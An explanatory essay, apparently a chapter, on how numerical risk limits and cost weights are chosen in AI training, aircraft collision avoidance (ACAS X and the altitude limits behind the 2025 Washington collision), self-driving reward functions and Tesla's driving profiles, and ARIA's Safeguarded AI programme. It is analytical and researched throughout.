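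That idea includes contestable choices. One of the 14 categories is "Controversial Topics, Politics", so an answer about a divisive political question could count as harmful. Pandit and colleagues applied a stricter rule to their own labels, counting any information that could help someone do harm as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. Under that rule, instructions for picking a lock would be unsafe even if the user were a locksmith's apprentice.

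Dai and colleagues also set the limit. Users had no say in the categories, the labels or the limit, and they cannot tell from the finished model that the limit was −3. HC-RLHF and LARA both learned what counts as harm from BeaverTails, the source of the 14 categories, so definitions from 2023 still shaped experiments in 2026.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, instead states its rules in prose and lets users' aims govern what the model does within fixed boundaries.

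Users therefore have a say in each conversation, which they did not have in Safe RLHF, although OpenAI alone sets the boundaries. Anyone can read the rules and object to them, which is hardly possible with "average cost at most −3". But nobody can calculate whether a model satisfies a rule written in prose, as they can with a limit on average cost. Nor does such a rule specify how much more help would justify a little more harm.

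A firm written boundary resembles a limit of zero violations, but training doesn't enforce it perfectly. Even after three rounds of training, 2.45% of the Safe RLHF model's test answers were harmful. A developer with written boundaries still has to decide how many violations in testing are too many to release the model, and that number is a limit even if the published rules don't include it.

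## Aircraft collision avoidance: alerts against collisions

Large airliners around the world carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and warns the pilots when one comes too close. A traffic advisory points out the other aircraft, but pilots must not manoeuvre because of it alone. A resolution advisory gives a vertical manoeuvre, such as a climb, which pilots train to follow immediately. TCAS is the last defence when air traffic control and the pilots' lookout have failed. Earlier and more frequent warnings could prevent more collisions, but each warning disrupts traffic, and pilots who hear many needless ones may stop trusting the system.

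Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand, and changing them is slow. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the few changes in version 7.1 took nearly six years. In 2009 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on a successor, ACAS X, which bases its advice on the solution to an MDP. Engineers choose the model and the penalties, and a computer works out the rules.

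### From costs to advice

A state in this MDP describes the positions and speeds of the aircraft and the advice already in force. Each action is a piece of advice or none, and the probabilities cover how the aircraft move and how the pilots respond. The harm to avoid is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The cost function charges for:

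- a near mid-air collision
- starting an alert (Holland and colleagues' usual word for a resolution advisory), with a higher charge the more the pilots must change their vertical speed
- strengthening an alert, for instance from a climb of 1,500 feet a minute to one of 2,500
- reversing an alert, for instance from "climb" to "descend"
- other changes from one piece of advice to another

Ending an alert earns a small reward, which discourages unnecessarily long alerts. Before flight, the computer finds the advice with the lowest expected total cost in every state and stores it in a table. In flight, the program estimates the state once a second and looks up the advice. Because its sensors are imprecise, it uses a weighted set of possible states rather than a single best guess.

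The costs determine when the program alerts. In an invented example, suppose an alert costs 1. If the program alerts now, the chance of a near collision is 0.1%. If it waits a few seconds, the other aircraft levels off nine times out of ten and no alert is needed. Otherwise, the program has to alert late, and the chance of a near collision is 2%. Waiting therefore gives an average of 0.1 alerts and 0.002 near collisions, compared with 1 alert and 0.001 near collisions for alerting now.

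| Cost of a near collision | Expected cost of alerting now | Expected cost of waiting | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.3 | Wait |
| 900 | 1.9 | 1.9 | Either |
| 2,000 | 3.0 | 4.1 | Alert now |

The tipping point is 900 because alerting now adds 0.9 alerts and prevents 0.001 near collisions.

### Nine rounds of tuning

The engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, whose work the FAA paid for, did not start by deciding how many alerts one near collision is worth. They found the costs by trial and error:

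1. Experts set the costs.
2. A computer solved the MDP and filled in the table.
3. Simulations ran ACAS X and TCAS through the same encounters.
4. Experts compared the results, ranked the behaviour they wanted to improve, and changed the costs that affected it or added new ones.

They went through nine versions in fifteen months. The main measure of safety was the risk ratio:

`risk ratio = chance of a near mid-air collision with the system / chance without it`

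The engineers estimated it from millions of simulated encounters based on nine months of US radar recordings. To count alerts, they replayed more than 100,000 real encounters from 21 busy areas around airports. They also examined hundreds of encounters one by one. ACAS X had to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure.

The first versions were safer than TCAS but would have been unpleasant to fly with. In one encounter, the first version reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The table shows how the engineers dealt with three of the faults.

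| Fault in early versions | Change to the costs | Ninth version compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| More orders to climb or descend than TCAS, in the first three versions | Higher cost for every alert, and a new cost that grows with the change in vertical speed | 28% fewer |
| Nearly five times as many reversals | Higher cost for a reversal, infinite cost for a second one | About two thirds fewer |
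| 54% more alerts that send an aircraft through the other's altitude | Costs that favour such crossings only when the aircraft are closing fast vertically | 53% fewer |

Because the penalty for a second reversal is infinite, the program can't choose one, however much it would reduce the risk. This part of the weighted sum therefore works like a limit of zero on second reversals.

### Results, and two sets of figures

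The ninth version had a risk ratio of 1.48%, compared with 3.60% for TCAS. Out of 1,000 near collisions that would happen with no system at all, about 36 would happen with TCAS and 15 with ACAS X. Holland and colleagues separate those that the system fails to prevent from those that it causes, for example by sending an aircraft into another's path:

| Near collisions, as a share of those without a system | TCAS | ACAS X |
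|---|---|---|
| Caused by the system | 1.62% | 0.81% |
| Not prevented | 1.90% | 0.67% |
| Total | 3.60% | 1.48% |

The TCAS figures are slightly inconsistent. The 1.90% is probably a misprint for 1.98%, which fits both the total and the 66% improvement that the paper reports.

ACAS X halves the number of near collisions that the avoidance system itself causes, but these make up more than half of the near collisions that remain. Holland and colleagues note that near collisions caused by the system usually get more attention in the analysis than those it fails to prevent. The risk ratio weights both kinds equally, so this preference affects the evaluation only when experts review the results.

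The paper also reports the overall fall in alerts as 59% in the abstract and summary table but 50% in the results section. The 59% figure is more likely to be right. The summary table lists reductions of 62% for major airlines, 64% for regional airlines and 52% for business jets. If those groups cover all the aircraft in the data, the overall reduction must lie between 52% and 64%. The paper consistently reports a 28% fall in disruptive alerts, those that order a climb or descent.

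All these results come from simulation, and the risk ratios assume that pilots respond to advice in a standard way. The alert counts also rely on recordings from a programme that monitors the advice TCAS gives, so the recordings probably include few encounters in which TCAS gave no advice. Replaying them would show most of the alerts that ACAS X avoids but could miss alerts that ACAS X would give and TCAS did not.

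### Costs as a means, measures as the limits

The cost function is a weighted sum. The engineers adjusted its weights whenever a measure came out badly, much as Safe RLHF raises or lowers its multiplier during training until the average cost meets the limit. The weights therefore don't represent anyone's judgment of how bad a near collision is, and Holland and colleagues don't even report them. The requirements that mattered were the bounds on the measures, such as a risk ratio of at most 3.60% and no more reversals than TCAS.

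Those bounds came from the performance of the old system, TCAS. This made them easy to defend, since nobody could complain that the new system was worse, and the engineers did not have to argue about how many collisions are acceptable. The bounds also carried over whatever balance TCAS had between safety and disruption.

A system could have met the requirement to match TCAS with the same risk ratio and even fewer alerts, or with the same number of alerts and an even lower risk. The experts' ranking of faults after each round determined where ACAS X ended up between those extremes. National flying practices also affected the ranking. About half of the TCAS alerts recorded near US airports occur when one aircraft passes 500 feet above or below another under visual rules, which is rare elsewhere. The engineers targeted these alerts and cut them by 67%. Such an alert is needless only if the aircraft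 stay 500 feet apart, which pilots judge partly by eye.

ACAS X breaks the requirement to match TCAS on every measure by strengthening its advice 6% more often. The engineers accepted this because ACAS X starts with the gentlest advice that seems safe and strengthens it only if the aircraft keep getting closer, whereas TCAS often starts with a climb or descent and relaxes it later. The exception seems sensible, but it means that the experts could waive the bounds, unlike the constraints in a PRISM query.

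### The altitude below which pilots get no advice

TCAS makes one of its most important trade-offs through altitude limits rather than costs. It gives no resolution advisories when an aircraft is below 900 feet above the ground and descending, or below 1,100 feet and climbing. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), a presentation by an accident investigator, describes these limits as a trade-off to minimise nuisance alerts. Near an airport, aircraft routinely fly close together, and an order to climb can interrupt a landing. The limits have the same effect as giving every resolution advisory below them an infinite cost. ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, has the same limits.

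On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. The jet's TCAS gave a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but it could not follow with an order to climb because the jet was already below 900 feet. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, found that TCAS had worked as designed.

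NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the accident mainly to the FAA and the air traffic system, not to the altitude limit. The first failure it describes is a helicopter route that let helicopters fly directly beneath airliners on their way to land. The board's statement of probable cause blames the FAA for putting the route there, not reviewing it and not acting on warnings, and the air traffic system for relying too heavily on visual separation, in which pilots keep clear of each other by sight. The helicopter crew's failure to keep clear by sight, the workload in the control tower and errors in the helicopter's altimeters also helped cause the accident. The board lists the limits of the warning systems on both aircraft further down, among the contributing factors.

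Still, the simulations suggest that the altitude limit mattered. With ACAS Xa on the jet and the altitude limits unchanged, the traffic advisory came eight seconds earlier. When the investigators lowered the limit for resolution advisories to 300 feet, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90%. Fitting the helicopter with ACAS Xr, a rotorcraft version still in development, cut the risk by more than half with the jet's TCAS unchanged. Wagner gives no figure for the nuisance alerts that a 300-foot limit would add, so these results don't show the full trade-off.

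### Reopening the choice

In January 2026 the NTSB made 50 recommendations, two of which concern the limits. It asked the FAA to evaluate whether lowering them in ACAS Xa is feasible (A-26-34) and, if the evaluation finds that this is safe, to require the change on every aircraft that must carry TCAS (A-26-35).

By then the engineers had reopened the question. RTCA, an independent US organisation, writes the technical standards for such equipment with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. According to RTCA's *Draft minutes for Joint SC147/WG75 108th Plenary meeting on 12 June 2025* (2025), an FAA representative said the committee had reconfirmed the altitude limits for ACAS Xa, but that opinions might change after the accident. Wes Olson, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, supported a review and wanted the airline pilots' union involved. The committee agreed to write a report on how to improve safety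 at low altitudes, for instance by lowering the limits "while maintaining acceptable nuisance alert rate".

That phrase correctly describes the problem as lowering the limit as far as possible while keeping nuisance alerts below some rate, but it doesn't specify the rate. To choose the limit, the committee needs both a figure for "acceptable" and an estimate of how many alerts each altitude would produce.

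In *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, NASA researchers Rorie and Sadler (2026) asked 12 airline and business-jet pilots for their views over five online sessions of about four hours. The pilots saw 11 scenarios as storyboards, some with the current limits and some with proposed limits of 500 feet on approach and 400 feet on departure. In one pair of scenarios, a landing aircraft meets traffic at 500 feet. Under the current limits, its pilots get only a traffic advisory. Under the proposed limits, they also get an order to climb.

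All 12 pilots wanted the limits changed, and 11 suggested altitudes for resolution advisories:

| Suggested limit | Pilots, for approach | Pilots, for departure |
|---|---|---|
| 800 or 900 feet | 1 | 2 |
| 500 or 600 feet | 7 | 6 |
| 200 or 300 feet | 2 | 3 |
| Ground level | 1 | 0 |

Seven pilots chose exactly 500 feet for approaches, the figure the researchers had shown them, but none chose the proposed 400 feet for departures. Several said they lacked the information to recommend an altitude. The pilots rated their workload on approach 7% to 8% higher with the proposed limits, but they did not consider this a serious objection if the danger was real.

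They worried more about nuisance alerts. They said that losing trust in the system would be "a disaster" and that an unnecessary order to climb could distract a crew from landing. They supported lower limits as long as nuisance alerts did not rise sharply. They also warned that, in the current design, an order to climb given at 950 feet disappears if the aircraft sinks below 900 feet before it responds, which can make the crew think they are now safe. Some recommended keeping such an order active below the limit.

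Rorie and Sadler acknowledge that the sessions could not test the pilots' condition, because every scenario involved a genuine threat. They add that presenting the study as a response to the Washington accident made pilots especially aware of the benefits, and that the sample may not be representative. The answers show, unsurprisingly, that pilots want advice when a collision is coming, but not how many unnecessary climbs during landing they would accept to get it.

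There is good reason to think that the old limits of 900 and 1,100 feet are too high for ACAS X, because they were chosen for TCAS, which alerts far more often. If ACAS X produces fewer nuisance alerts at every altitude, it could operate closer to the ground without increasing the total number pilots receive. The 2013 results support this only indirectly. Alerts fell by 74% in the airspace around the busiest airports but by 25% around smaller airports with control towers, and the recordings are unlikely to include many encounters below the limits. The 90% reduction in the NTSB's simulations is for a limit of 300 feet, so it doesn't apply to the 500 feet that the pilots considered. New simulations of ordinary low-altitude traffic would be much more informative than further interviews.

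The committee planned to deliver its report in June 2026. RTCA's *114th Meeting* (2026), the agenda for 30 July, lists a motion to send the report to the committee that oversees RTCA's standards work. The report can only recommend new limits, and changing the standard would take further work. Only members of the two committees can read internal reports, according to RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2026). The same summary states that RTCA, as an independent body, does not have to answer NTSB recommendations, although it intended to reply to one about ACAS Xr. The decision also matters outside the United States, because the European Union published rules in February 2025 to bring ACAS Xa into its airspace.

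### The dispute in Congress

The Senate passed its response to the accident, the ROTOR Act, in December 2025. The House worked on a broader bill, the ALERT Act. When its sponsors introduced it in February 2026, the NTSB objected that it did not fully implement the recommendations on altitude limits. The bill required a study, but the committee receiving the results only had to consider them.

The House strengthened this part. The version it passed in April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), gives the FAA 180 days to evaluate the hazards and benefits of lower limits. The FAA must consult airlines, manufacturers, pilots, controllers and the NTSB, and must consider false alerts as well as collisions. If the evaluation finds that the limits "can be safely decreased", the FAA must work with the standards organisation to lower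 them. The bill doesn't define "safely", so it too leaves the acceptable rate of nuisance alerts open. Work on the standard comes after a separate rule requiring ACAS Xa on airliners, so the FAA could meet every deadline and still not start that work for more than three and a half years. Aircraft that needed an upgrade to meet the new standard could have until the end of 2033.

The two chambers argued mostly about other equipment. Aircraft in busy airspace must already broadcast their positions, but they don't have to carry ADS-B In, which receives these broadcasts from other aircraft and shows them to the pilots. The NTSB found that a warning system using ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. The board wanted it on all aircraft in that airspace and objected that the House bill, as introduced, covered too few. The dispute over the military's freedom to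 fly without broadcasting held up the negotiations longest.

Congressional leaders announced a compromise called the ROTOR Act on 7 December 2026. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) reports that it requires ADS-B In by the end of 2031 and restricts the military exemption. It also directs the FAA to develop a plan to advance ACAS X and similar collision avoidance technology, partly to improve protection at low altitude. Both chambers still had to vote on it, and ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reported that the vote was likely that week, as part of a larger spending bill.

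## Self-driving cars: crash risk against progress

The engineers behind ACAS X changed its weights many times but checked each version against explicit measures of safety. Researchers who train self-driving cars also adjust weights, often without stating how many crashes would be acceptable. They reward the car for progress and penalize it for collisions, and the balance between the two implies an acceptable crash rate, even if nobody has calculated it.

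*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines published reward functions, the formulas that turn a car's behaviour into points. It reviews 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and looks closely at ten of them. Eight research teams explained how they had arrived at their formulas, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove to their satisfaction.

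### The crash rate implied by a set of weights

The calculation compares a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. Most people would rather leave a car parked than send it on a trip that is certain to end in a crash. Knox and colleagues could make this calculation for nine reward functions, and seven of them score the crash higher than the parked car. One of the seven was for a racing game, where real-world safety doesn't apply.

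The 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, contains an extreme case. The car earns 1 point for each metre of progress, loses 2 points for moving entirely into the wrong lane, and loses 0.00002 points for a collision that causes maximum damage. A one-kilometre trip that ends in a crash halfway scores about 501 points, while a parked car scores 0. Crashing lowers the score mainly because it ends the trip, so the car misses the points for the remaining distance.

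Under the other two functions, the parked car scores higher than the crash, so there is some crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. One of these functions comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and others about crossing an intersection. The car loses 0.01 points every fifth of a second, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, and the time limit is 20 seconds.

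| Outcome | Points for time | Other points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful crossing (4 seconds) | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Crash halfway (2 seconds) | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Car never moves (20 seconds) | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Compared with never moving, a successful crossing gains 1.8 points and a crash loses 9.1. Driving and staying put therefore tie at 9.1/1.8, or about five, successful crossings for each crash. The crossing is about 20 metres long, and the crash adds half a crossing:

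`distance per crash = (9.1/1.8 + 0.5) × 0.02 km = 0.11 km`

Under these weights, a car that crashes every 120 metres scores better than one that never sets off.

The result also depends on the time limit, which isn't obviously a safety setting. Isele and others allowed 60 seconds at intersections where the car's view was blocked, so a car that never moves loses 3 points instead of 1. If a successful crossing still takes 4 seconds, the car needs fewer than two successes per crash for driving to be worthwhile.

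### The comparison with human drivers

The strictest of the nine reward functions belongs to LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. It implies one crash every 1.02 kilometres. (The paper prints a score of −515.71 for the trip that crashes, but its own formula gives about −2,342, and the 1.02 follows from the correct score.)

Knox and colleagues compare these figures with crashes that US drivers have reported to the police. They estimate the crash rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds by taking the rate for all drivers of that age, who crash more often than any other age group, and multiplying it by 37. None of the nine reward functions requires a car to drive more safely than these drunk teenagers. Even under the LeTS-Drive weights, driving would be worthwhile for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they do.

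The comparison is imperfect because people don't report every bump to the police, and the LeTS-Drive calculation assumes a collision at about 5 kilometres an hour. But differences like these seem unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

The factor of 2,000 implies that the drunk teenagers crash roughly once every 2,000 kilometres. The penalty for a collision at Isele's intersection would have to be about 180,000 points, instead of 10, to require a car to be that safe. Few people could tell from the formula that 10 was 18,000 times too small.

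Small penalties can be useful in practice, because a large one can teach a controller that has just started learning never to move, as happened with some of the simulated robots. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with either a better policy or a small penalty that rises to its proper value as the driving improves. Either way, the designer has to decide the proper value.

### What the results mean for cars on the road

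The crash rates apply to research code, most of which its developers ran only in simulators. They don't estimate how often any car on the road crashes or how much risk its manufacturer accepts. A manufacturer may use very different weights, or may not train its cars this way.

Even for the research code, the implied rate is the crash rate below which driving scores better than staying parked, not a forecast of how often the car will crash. A car trained with Isele's weights still loses 10 points for every crash, so training should push its crash rate well below one every 110 metres if the car can learn to do better.

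Outsiders mostly have to judge self-driving cars on public roads by their results. When Knox and colleagues wrote, California required a report on every collision involving a self-driving car, and people sometimes used these reports to calculate the distance driven per collision. In that figure, a collision that causes a scratch counts the same as one that causes a death.

The method can apply to any controller with known weights. Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing every outcome in money to make the weights easier to judge. Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death, known as the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was 11.6 million dollars.

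### A truck that takes the weights as an input

A driving policy can take its weights as an input, as the home robot that adjusted its distance from people did, so a user can change them without retraining the policy. Researchers vary the weights throughout training, and the policy learns how to drive under each combination.

Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, did this for a simulated 44-tonne electric truck on a three-lane highway. About once a second, the truck chooses whether to change speed, change lanes or adjust its gap to the vehicle ahead. It has three objectives, all in euros:

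- **Safety:** it earns €4.41 for completing a 3-kilometre trip and loses €1,000 for a collision.
- **Time:** the driver costs €50 an hour.
- **Energy:** electricity costs €0.50 per kilowatt-hour.

As on the rescue map, the program looks for weights at which the best policies found so far tie, and picks those where it estimates the most room for improvement. It then trains the truck on both these weights and earlier ones, so that the truck retains what it has learned.

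Every term is in euros, so with equal weights the sum is the owner's profit. Doubling the weight on time has the same effect as doubling the driver's wage. Halving the weight on safety halves the price of a crash, but it also halves the payment for arriving.

On an empty road, one choice of weights gave an average speed of 19.0 metres per second and cost €1.63 for electricity and €2.20 for the driver. Another gave 21.2 metres per second and cost €1.76 for electricity and €1.98 for the driver. The second total, €3.74, is close to the calculated minimum of €3.68. Two policies that moved at less than 2 metres per second and never arrived are also on the front, because they used so little electricity.

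Whatever the weights, a separate rule blocks any lane change when the gaps between vehicles are too small. When the researchers removed this rule, they found fewer policies that avoided collisions.

The evidence on safety is thin. The published fronts include only policies that had no collision, but the researchers tested each policy on just five trips. A policy that crashed the truck on one trip in ten would have a 59% chance of passing that test. All the trips were on a simulated highway, without intersections or city traffic.

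One can apply the method of Knox and colleagues to this truck. With equal weights, a successful trip earns €4.41 − €3.74, or €0.67. A crash halfway costs €1,000 plus about €1.87 for electricity and the driver. If a parked truck costs nothing, the profit from about 1,500 successful trips covers one crash, so driving breaks even with parking at one crash every 4,500 kilometres. If the owner has to pay the driver to sit in the parked truck until the time limit, as in the simulation, that distance falls to about 870 kilometres. The estimated distance per crash for drunk teenage drivers lies between the two.

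That is far stricter than the older research code, but the price of €1,000 covers only the part of an insurance claim that the truck's owner pays. The formula leaves out injuries to anyone the truck hits. If one crash in a hundred killed somebody, the US value of a statistical life would add an average of $116,000 per crash, roughly a hundred times the price in the study.

### A car with adjustable driving styles

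A passenger might also want to adjust how the car drives. Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, trained a simulated car in CARLA with four adjustable weights, for speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness. The aggressiveness term rewards hard acceleration and sharp turns, while the comfort term penalises sudden changes. The penalties for collisions, leaving the road, straying out of lane and breaking the speed limit belong to a core reward that stays the same whatever weights the user chooses.

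At one intersection, the car's sideways acceleration was 0.9 metres per second squared with all the weight on comfort and peaked at 4.2 with all the weight on aggressiveness. In a larger test, the car drove faster on average with more weight on speed, and more slowly and smoothly with more weight on comfort.

The car still drove poorly. It completed only 57% of its route on average, and the researchers left out traffic lights. They averaged the collision rates over all driving styles, so the rates don't show whether aggressive driving caused more crashes.

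Preventing users from changing the collision penalty is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee the same level of safety for every driving style. The penalty is still one term in a sum, so if a style rewards hard cornering enough, the car could accept a slightly higher risk of collision to get that reward. Ranking the rules so that style only decides between equally safe options would prevent this.

### Tesla's profiles and the rolling stop

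Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) already lets drivers on public roads choose between driving styles by selecting a profile. The system steers, brakes and accelerates, but requires an attentive driver at all times. The profiles are not known to be formal bounds on risk, or even weights like those in the two studies. Tesla's descriptions of the two settings discussed here give speeds and conditions, but no expected number of crashes.

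One such setting let the car roll slowly through an intersection where traffic from every direction has to stop. Tesla introduced it in October 2020 for a limited group of drivers testing an early version of FSD. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which the company submitted to the US regulator, the car would do this only if:

- the driver's profile settings allowed it
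- the car was approaching an all-way stop
- the car was travelling below 5.6 miles (9 kilometres) an hour
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there
- it had sufficient visibility
- every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less

If any condition failed, the car was supposed to stop completely. Because the conditions were fixed, a driver's hurry could not outweigh the safety of a pedestrian the car had detected, but they did not protect a pedestrian it had missed. Tesla also had to choose the 5.6 and 30 figures, and the report doesn't explain how it did so.

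The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), met Tesla twice in January 2022 to discuss the function. On 20 January, the day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to recall all 53,822 cars that had the software. It removed the function with an update sent over the internet, so owners didn't have to visit a garage.

NHTSA warned that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries linked to the rolling-stop function, but the recall report doesn't include the number of rolling stops the cars had made, so nobody can calculate a crash rate. NHTSA didn't need a crash rate to object, because the function broke traffic law by design.

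A larger recall, of 362,758 cars, followed in February 2023, again under pressure from NHTSA. Fortune (2023) reported that the software could behave unsafely around intersections and did not always follow speed limits.

### The "Mad Max" profile

In October 2025 Tesla added a profile called Mad Max. According to the release note, reproduced in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, it has "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY", an existing profile. Some drivers wrote on social media that cars using Mad Max could exceed the speed limit.

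Shepardson (2025) reported on 24 October that NHTSA was seeking information from Tesla about the profile. Carrier Management (2025) quoted the agency as saying that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle" and for obeying traffic laws.

NHTSA had already opened a wider investigation on 7 October. Its *ODI Resume* (2025), the opening document, covers about 2.9 million Teslas and 58 reports of traffic violations with FSD switched on, such as running red lights and entering oncoming lanes. The reports include 14 crashes and 23 injuries. They predate the Mad Max profile, so they can't show whether it is more dangerous than the others.

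The document repeats that the driver "remains fully responsible at all times", but the investigation examines whether drivers can meet that responsibility. In some of the incidents, the car moved into an oncoming lane and gave the driver little warning or opportunity to intervene. A faster profile could make this worse, since the car travels farther while the driver reacts.

By December 2025 NHTSA had 80 reports. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency sent Tesla detailed questions about red lights, wrong lanes, railway crossings and warnings to drivers, but didn't ask about the speed profiles. The investigation was still open in March 2026, when Electrek reported that NHTSA had two other inquiries into FSD, one into crashes in poor visibility and one into Tesla's crash reporting.

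Tesla had to remove the rolling stop in 2022, even though drivers were responsible for their cars and had to switch the feature on themselves. NHTSA's statement about drivers' responsibility therefore leaves open whether Tesla should offer the profile.

### People who did not pick the setting

A driver who selects a faster profile gets all of the time it saves but bears only part of the risk. In a hypothetical example, a faster profile saves the driver time worth 10 cents per trip and causes one extra crash per million trips. Each crash costs the driver $60,000 and other people another $60,000. The extra risk costs the driver 6 cents per trip, so the profile looks worthwhile to the driver. But the total cost is 12 cents per trip, more than the time is worth.

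Better preference elicitation would not fix this, because the driver's answers don't include the harm to a cyclist or to a family in another car. A program could learn the driver's trade-off perfectly and still choose the faster profile. Insurance premiums and lawsuits make the driver pay for some of that harm, but usually only after a crash. The truck study also leaves out harm to others, since it counts only the owner's share of a crash's cost.

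Responsibility is harder to assign when the customer is only a passenger. In September 2026, NHTSA received a petition citing three videos and alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) shows that the agency opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition. The resume covers about 1,000 vehicles and lists no crashes or injuries. If the allegation is true, children crossing the road face a risk that neither they nor the passengers chose.

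## Safeguarded AI: a programme to let stakeholders set the risk limits

In most of the cases so far, engineers, researchers or a company chose the limit, and the people it affected had little say. In October 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public agency, invited proposals for research into how those people could take part. ARIA gave its Safeguarded AI programme £59 million. The programme's main aim was to let AI run things such as electricity grids with a mathematical guarantee that the risk of harm stays below a set numerical limit. A much smaller part of the programme, with £3.4 million, dealt with who should set that limit.

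### The original design

David Dalrymple, a software engineer, designed the programme and led it at first. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, argues that testing gives little assurance about an AI system, because testers can try only a finite number of situations and users will create others. The proposed alternative is a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only within agreed limits. It needs three things:

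- **A world model:** a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and how they change.
- **A safety specification:** a formal statement of what counts as harm, with an upper limit on its probability.
- **A certificate:** a proof that the controller meets the specification in the world model, in a form that a simple program can check.

Dalrymple wanted to allow world models much more general than MDPs, and specifications much more general than "at most 0.5 fire zones on average". World models could have infinitely many states and combine physics, software and chance. They could leave unknown probabilities open, and the guarantee would have to hold whatever their values, as with interval MDPs. AI systems would help write the models and would search for the proofs. Nobody would have to trust those systems, because people would audit the model and the checker would reject any faulty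 proof.

Dalrymple's sample specification limits the probability that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Under that definition, a rescue robot that arrives too late harms nobody, because the casualties would have been harmed even if it had done nothing. A separate part of the specification would have to count delay as poor performance, so choosing the definition of harm decides part of the trade-off before anyone sets the probability limit.

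Dalrymple also hoped the programme would lead rival countries and companies to agree to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. A simple game-theoretic model suggested that they might agree if the research took less than 15 years and the gatekeepers preserved more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

### The choice of limits as a research problem

Dalrymple saw a substantial risk in the programme's success, because a method that makes AI obey any specification will also make it obey one that neglects the people affected. Technical area 1.4, "sociotechnical integration", was meant to address this risk. Its researchers would develop ways for groups to agree on specifications and acceptable risks, and to decide whether to deploy a system. The groups would see the guarantees the software had proved, along with sample runs, before choosing.

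ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the call for proposals of 15 October 2024, offered the £3.4 million to two to six teams for up to 18 months. ARIA wanted tools for deliberation, such as Polis, software that maps the opinions of large groups. It also wanted "quantitative bargaining solutions", which are mathematical rules for settling differences that remain after discussion. Other topics included the governance of organisations that develop such AI and the sharing of its economic benefits.

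The call also covers societal risk curves, which are common in nuclear energy and aviation. These curves show how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. Suppose one technology kills one person every year and another kills 100 people at once every century. Both average one death a year, so they either both meet or both fail any bound on expected deaths. Their curves differ because only the second ever kills more than one person at once. A public that especially fears disasters could accept the first technology and reject the second.

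ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on technical area 1.4 names six funded teams:

| Leads | Subject |
|---|---|
| Markus Brill (Warwick) | Combining people's preferences about AI safety |
| Aviv Ovadya (AI & Democracy Foundation) | Writing specifications through deliberation |
| Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe (Meaning Alignment Institute) | Encouraging research on better formal models of society |
| Cullen O'Keefe (Institute for Law & AI) | AI that follows the law |
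| Alex Petropoulos (Centre for Future Generations) | Using AI to help govern organisations that develop advanced AI |
| Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe (Birmingham), Yang Zhang (CISPA) | Verifying that AI is safe while protecting private information |

The first two projects deal most directly with how a group chooses a limit. Brill's team set out to find ways to elicit people's views on acceptable risk and combine them into a specification that a gatekeeper could use.

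### Averaging people's weights

The rescue robot shows why combining stakeholders' wishes is difficult. Route B averages 6.66 blocks and 1.12 fire zones, while route C averages 8.89 blocks and avoids fire entirely. Suppose the paramedics and the fire service have to agree on a policy. The paramedics care only about distance because casualties are waiting, while the fire service, which owns the robot, cares only about fire zones.

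The simplest method is to ask each party for its weights and average them. The paramedics put all their weight on distance and the fire service puts all its weight on fire, so the average is half on each. B then has the better (lower) score, 3.89 against 4.45, so the robot takes B on every mission and the fire service gets nothing from the compromise.

The result also depends on the units, even if neither party's preferences change. If crossing a fire zone takes four seconds and the model counts seconds in the fire instead of zones, B scores 0.5 × 6.66 + 0.5 × 4.48 = 5.57. C still scores 4.45, so the robot now takes C on every mission and the paramedics get nothing.

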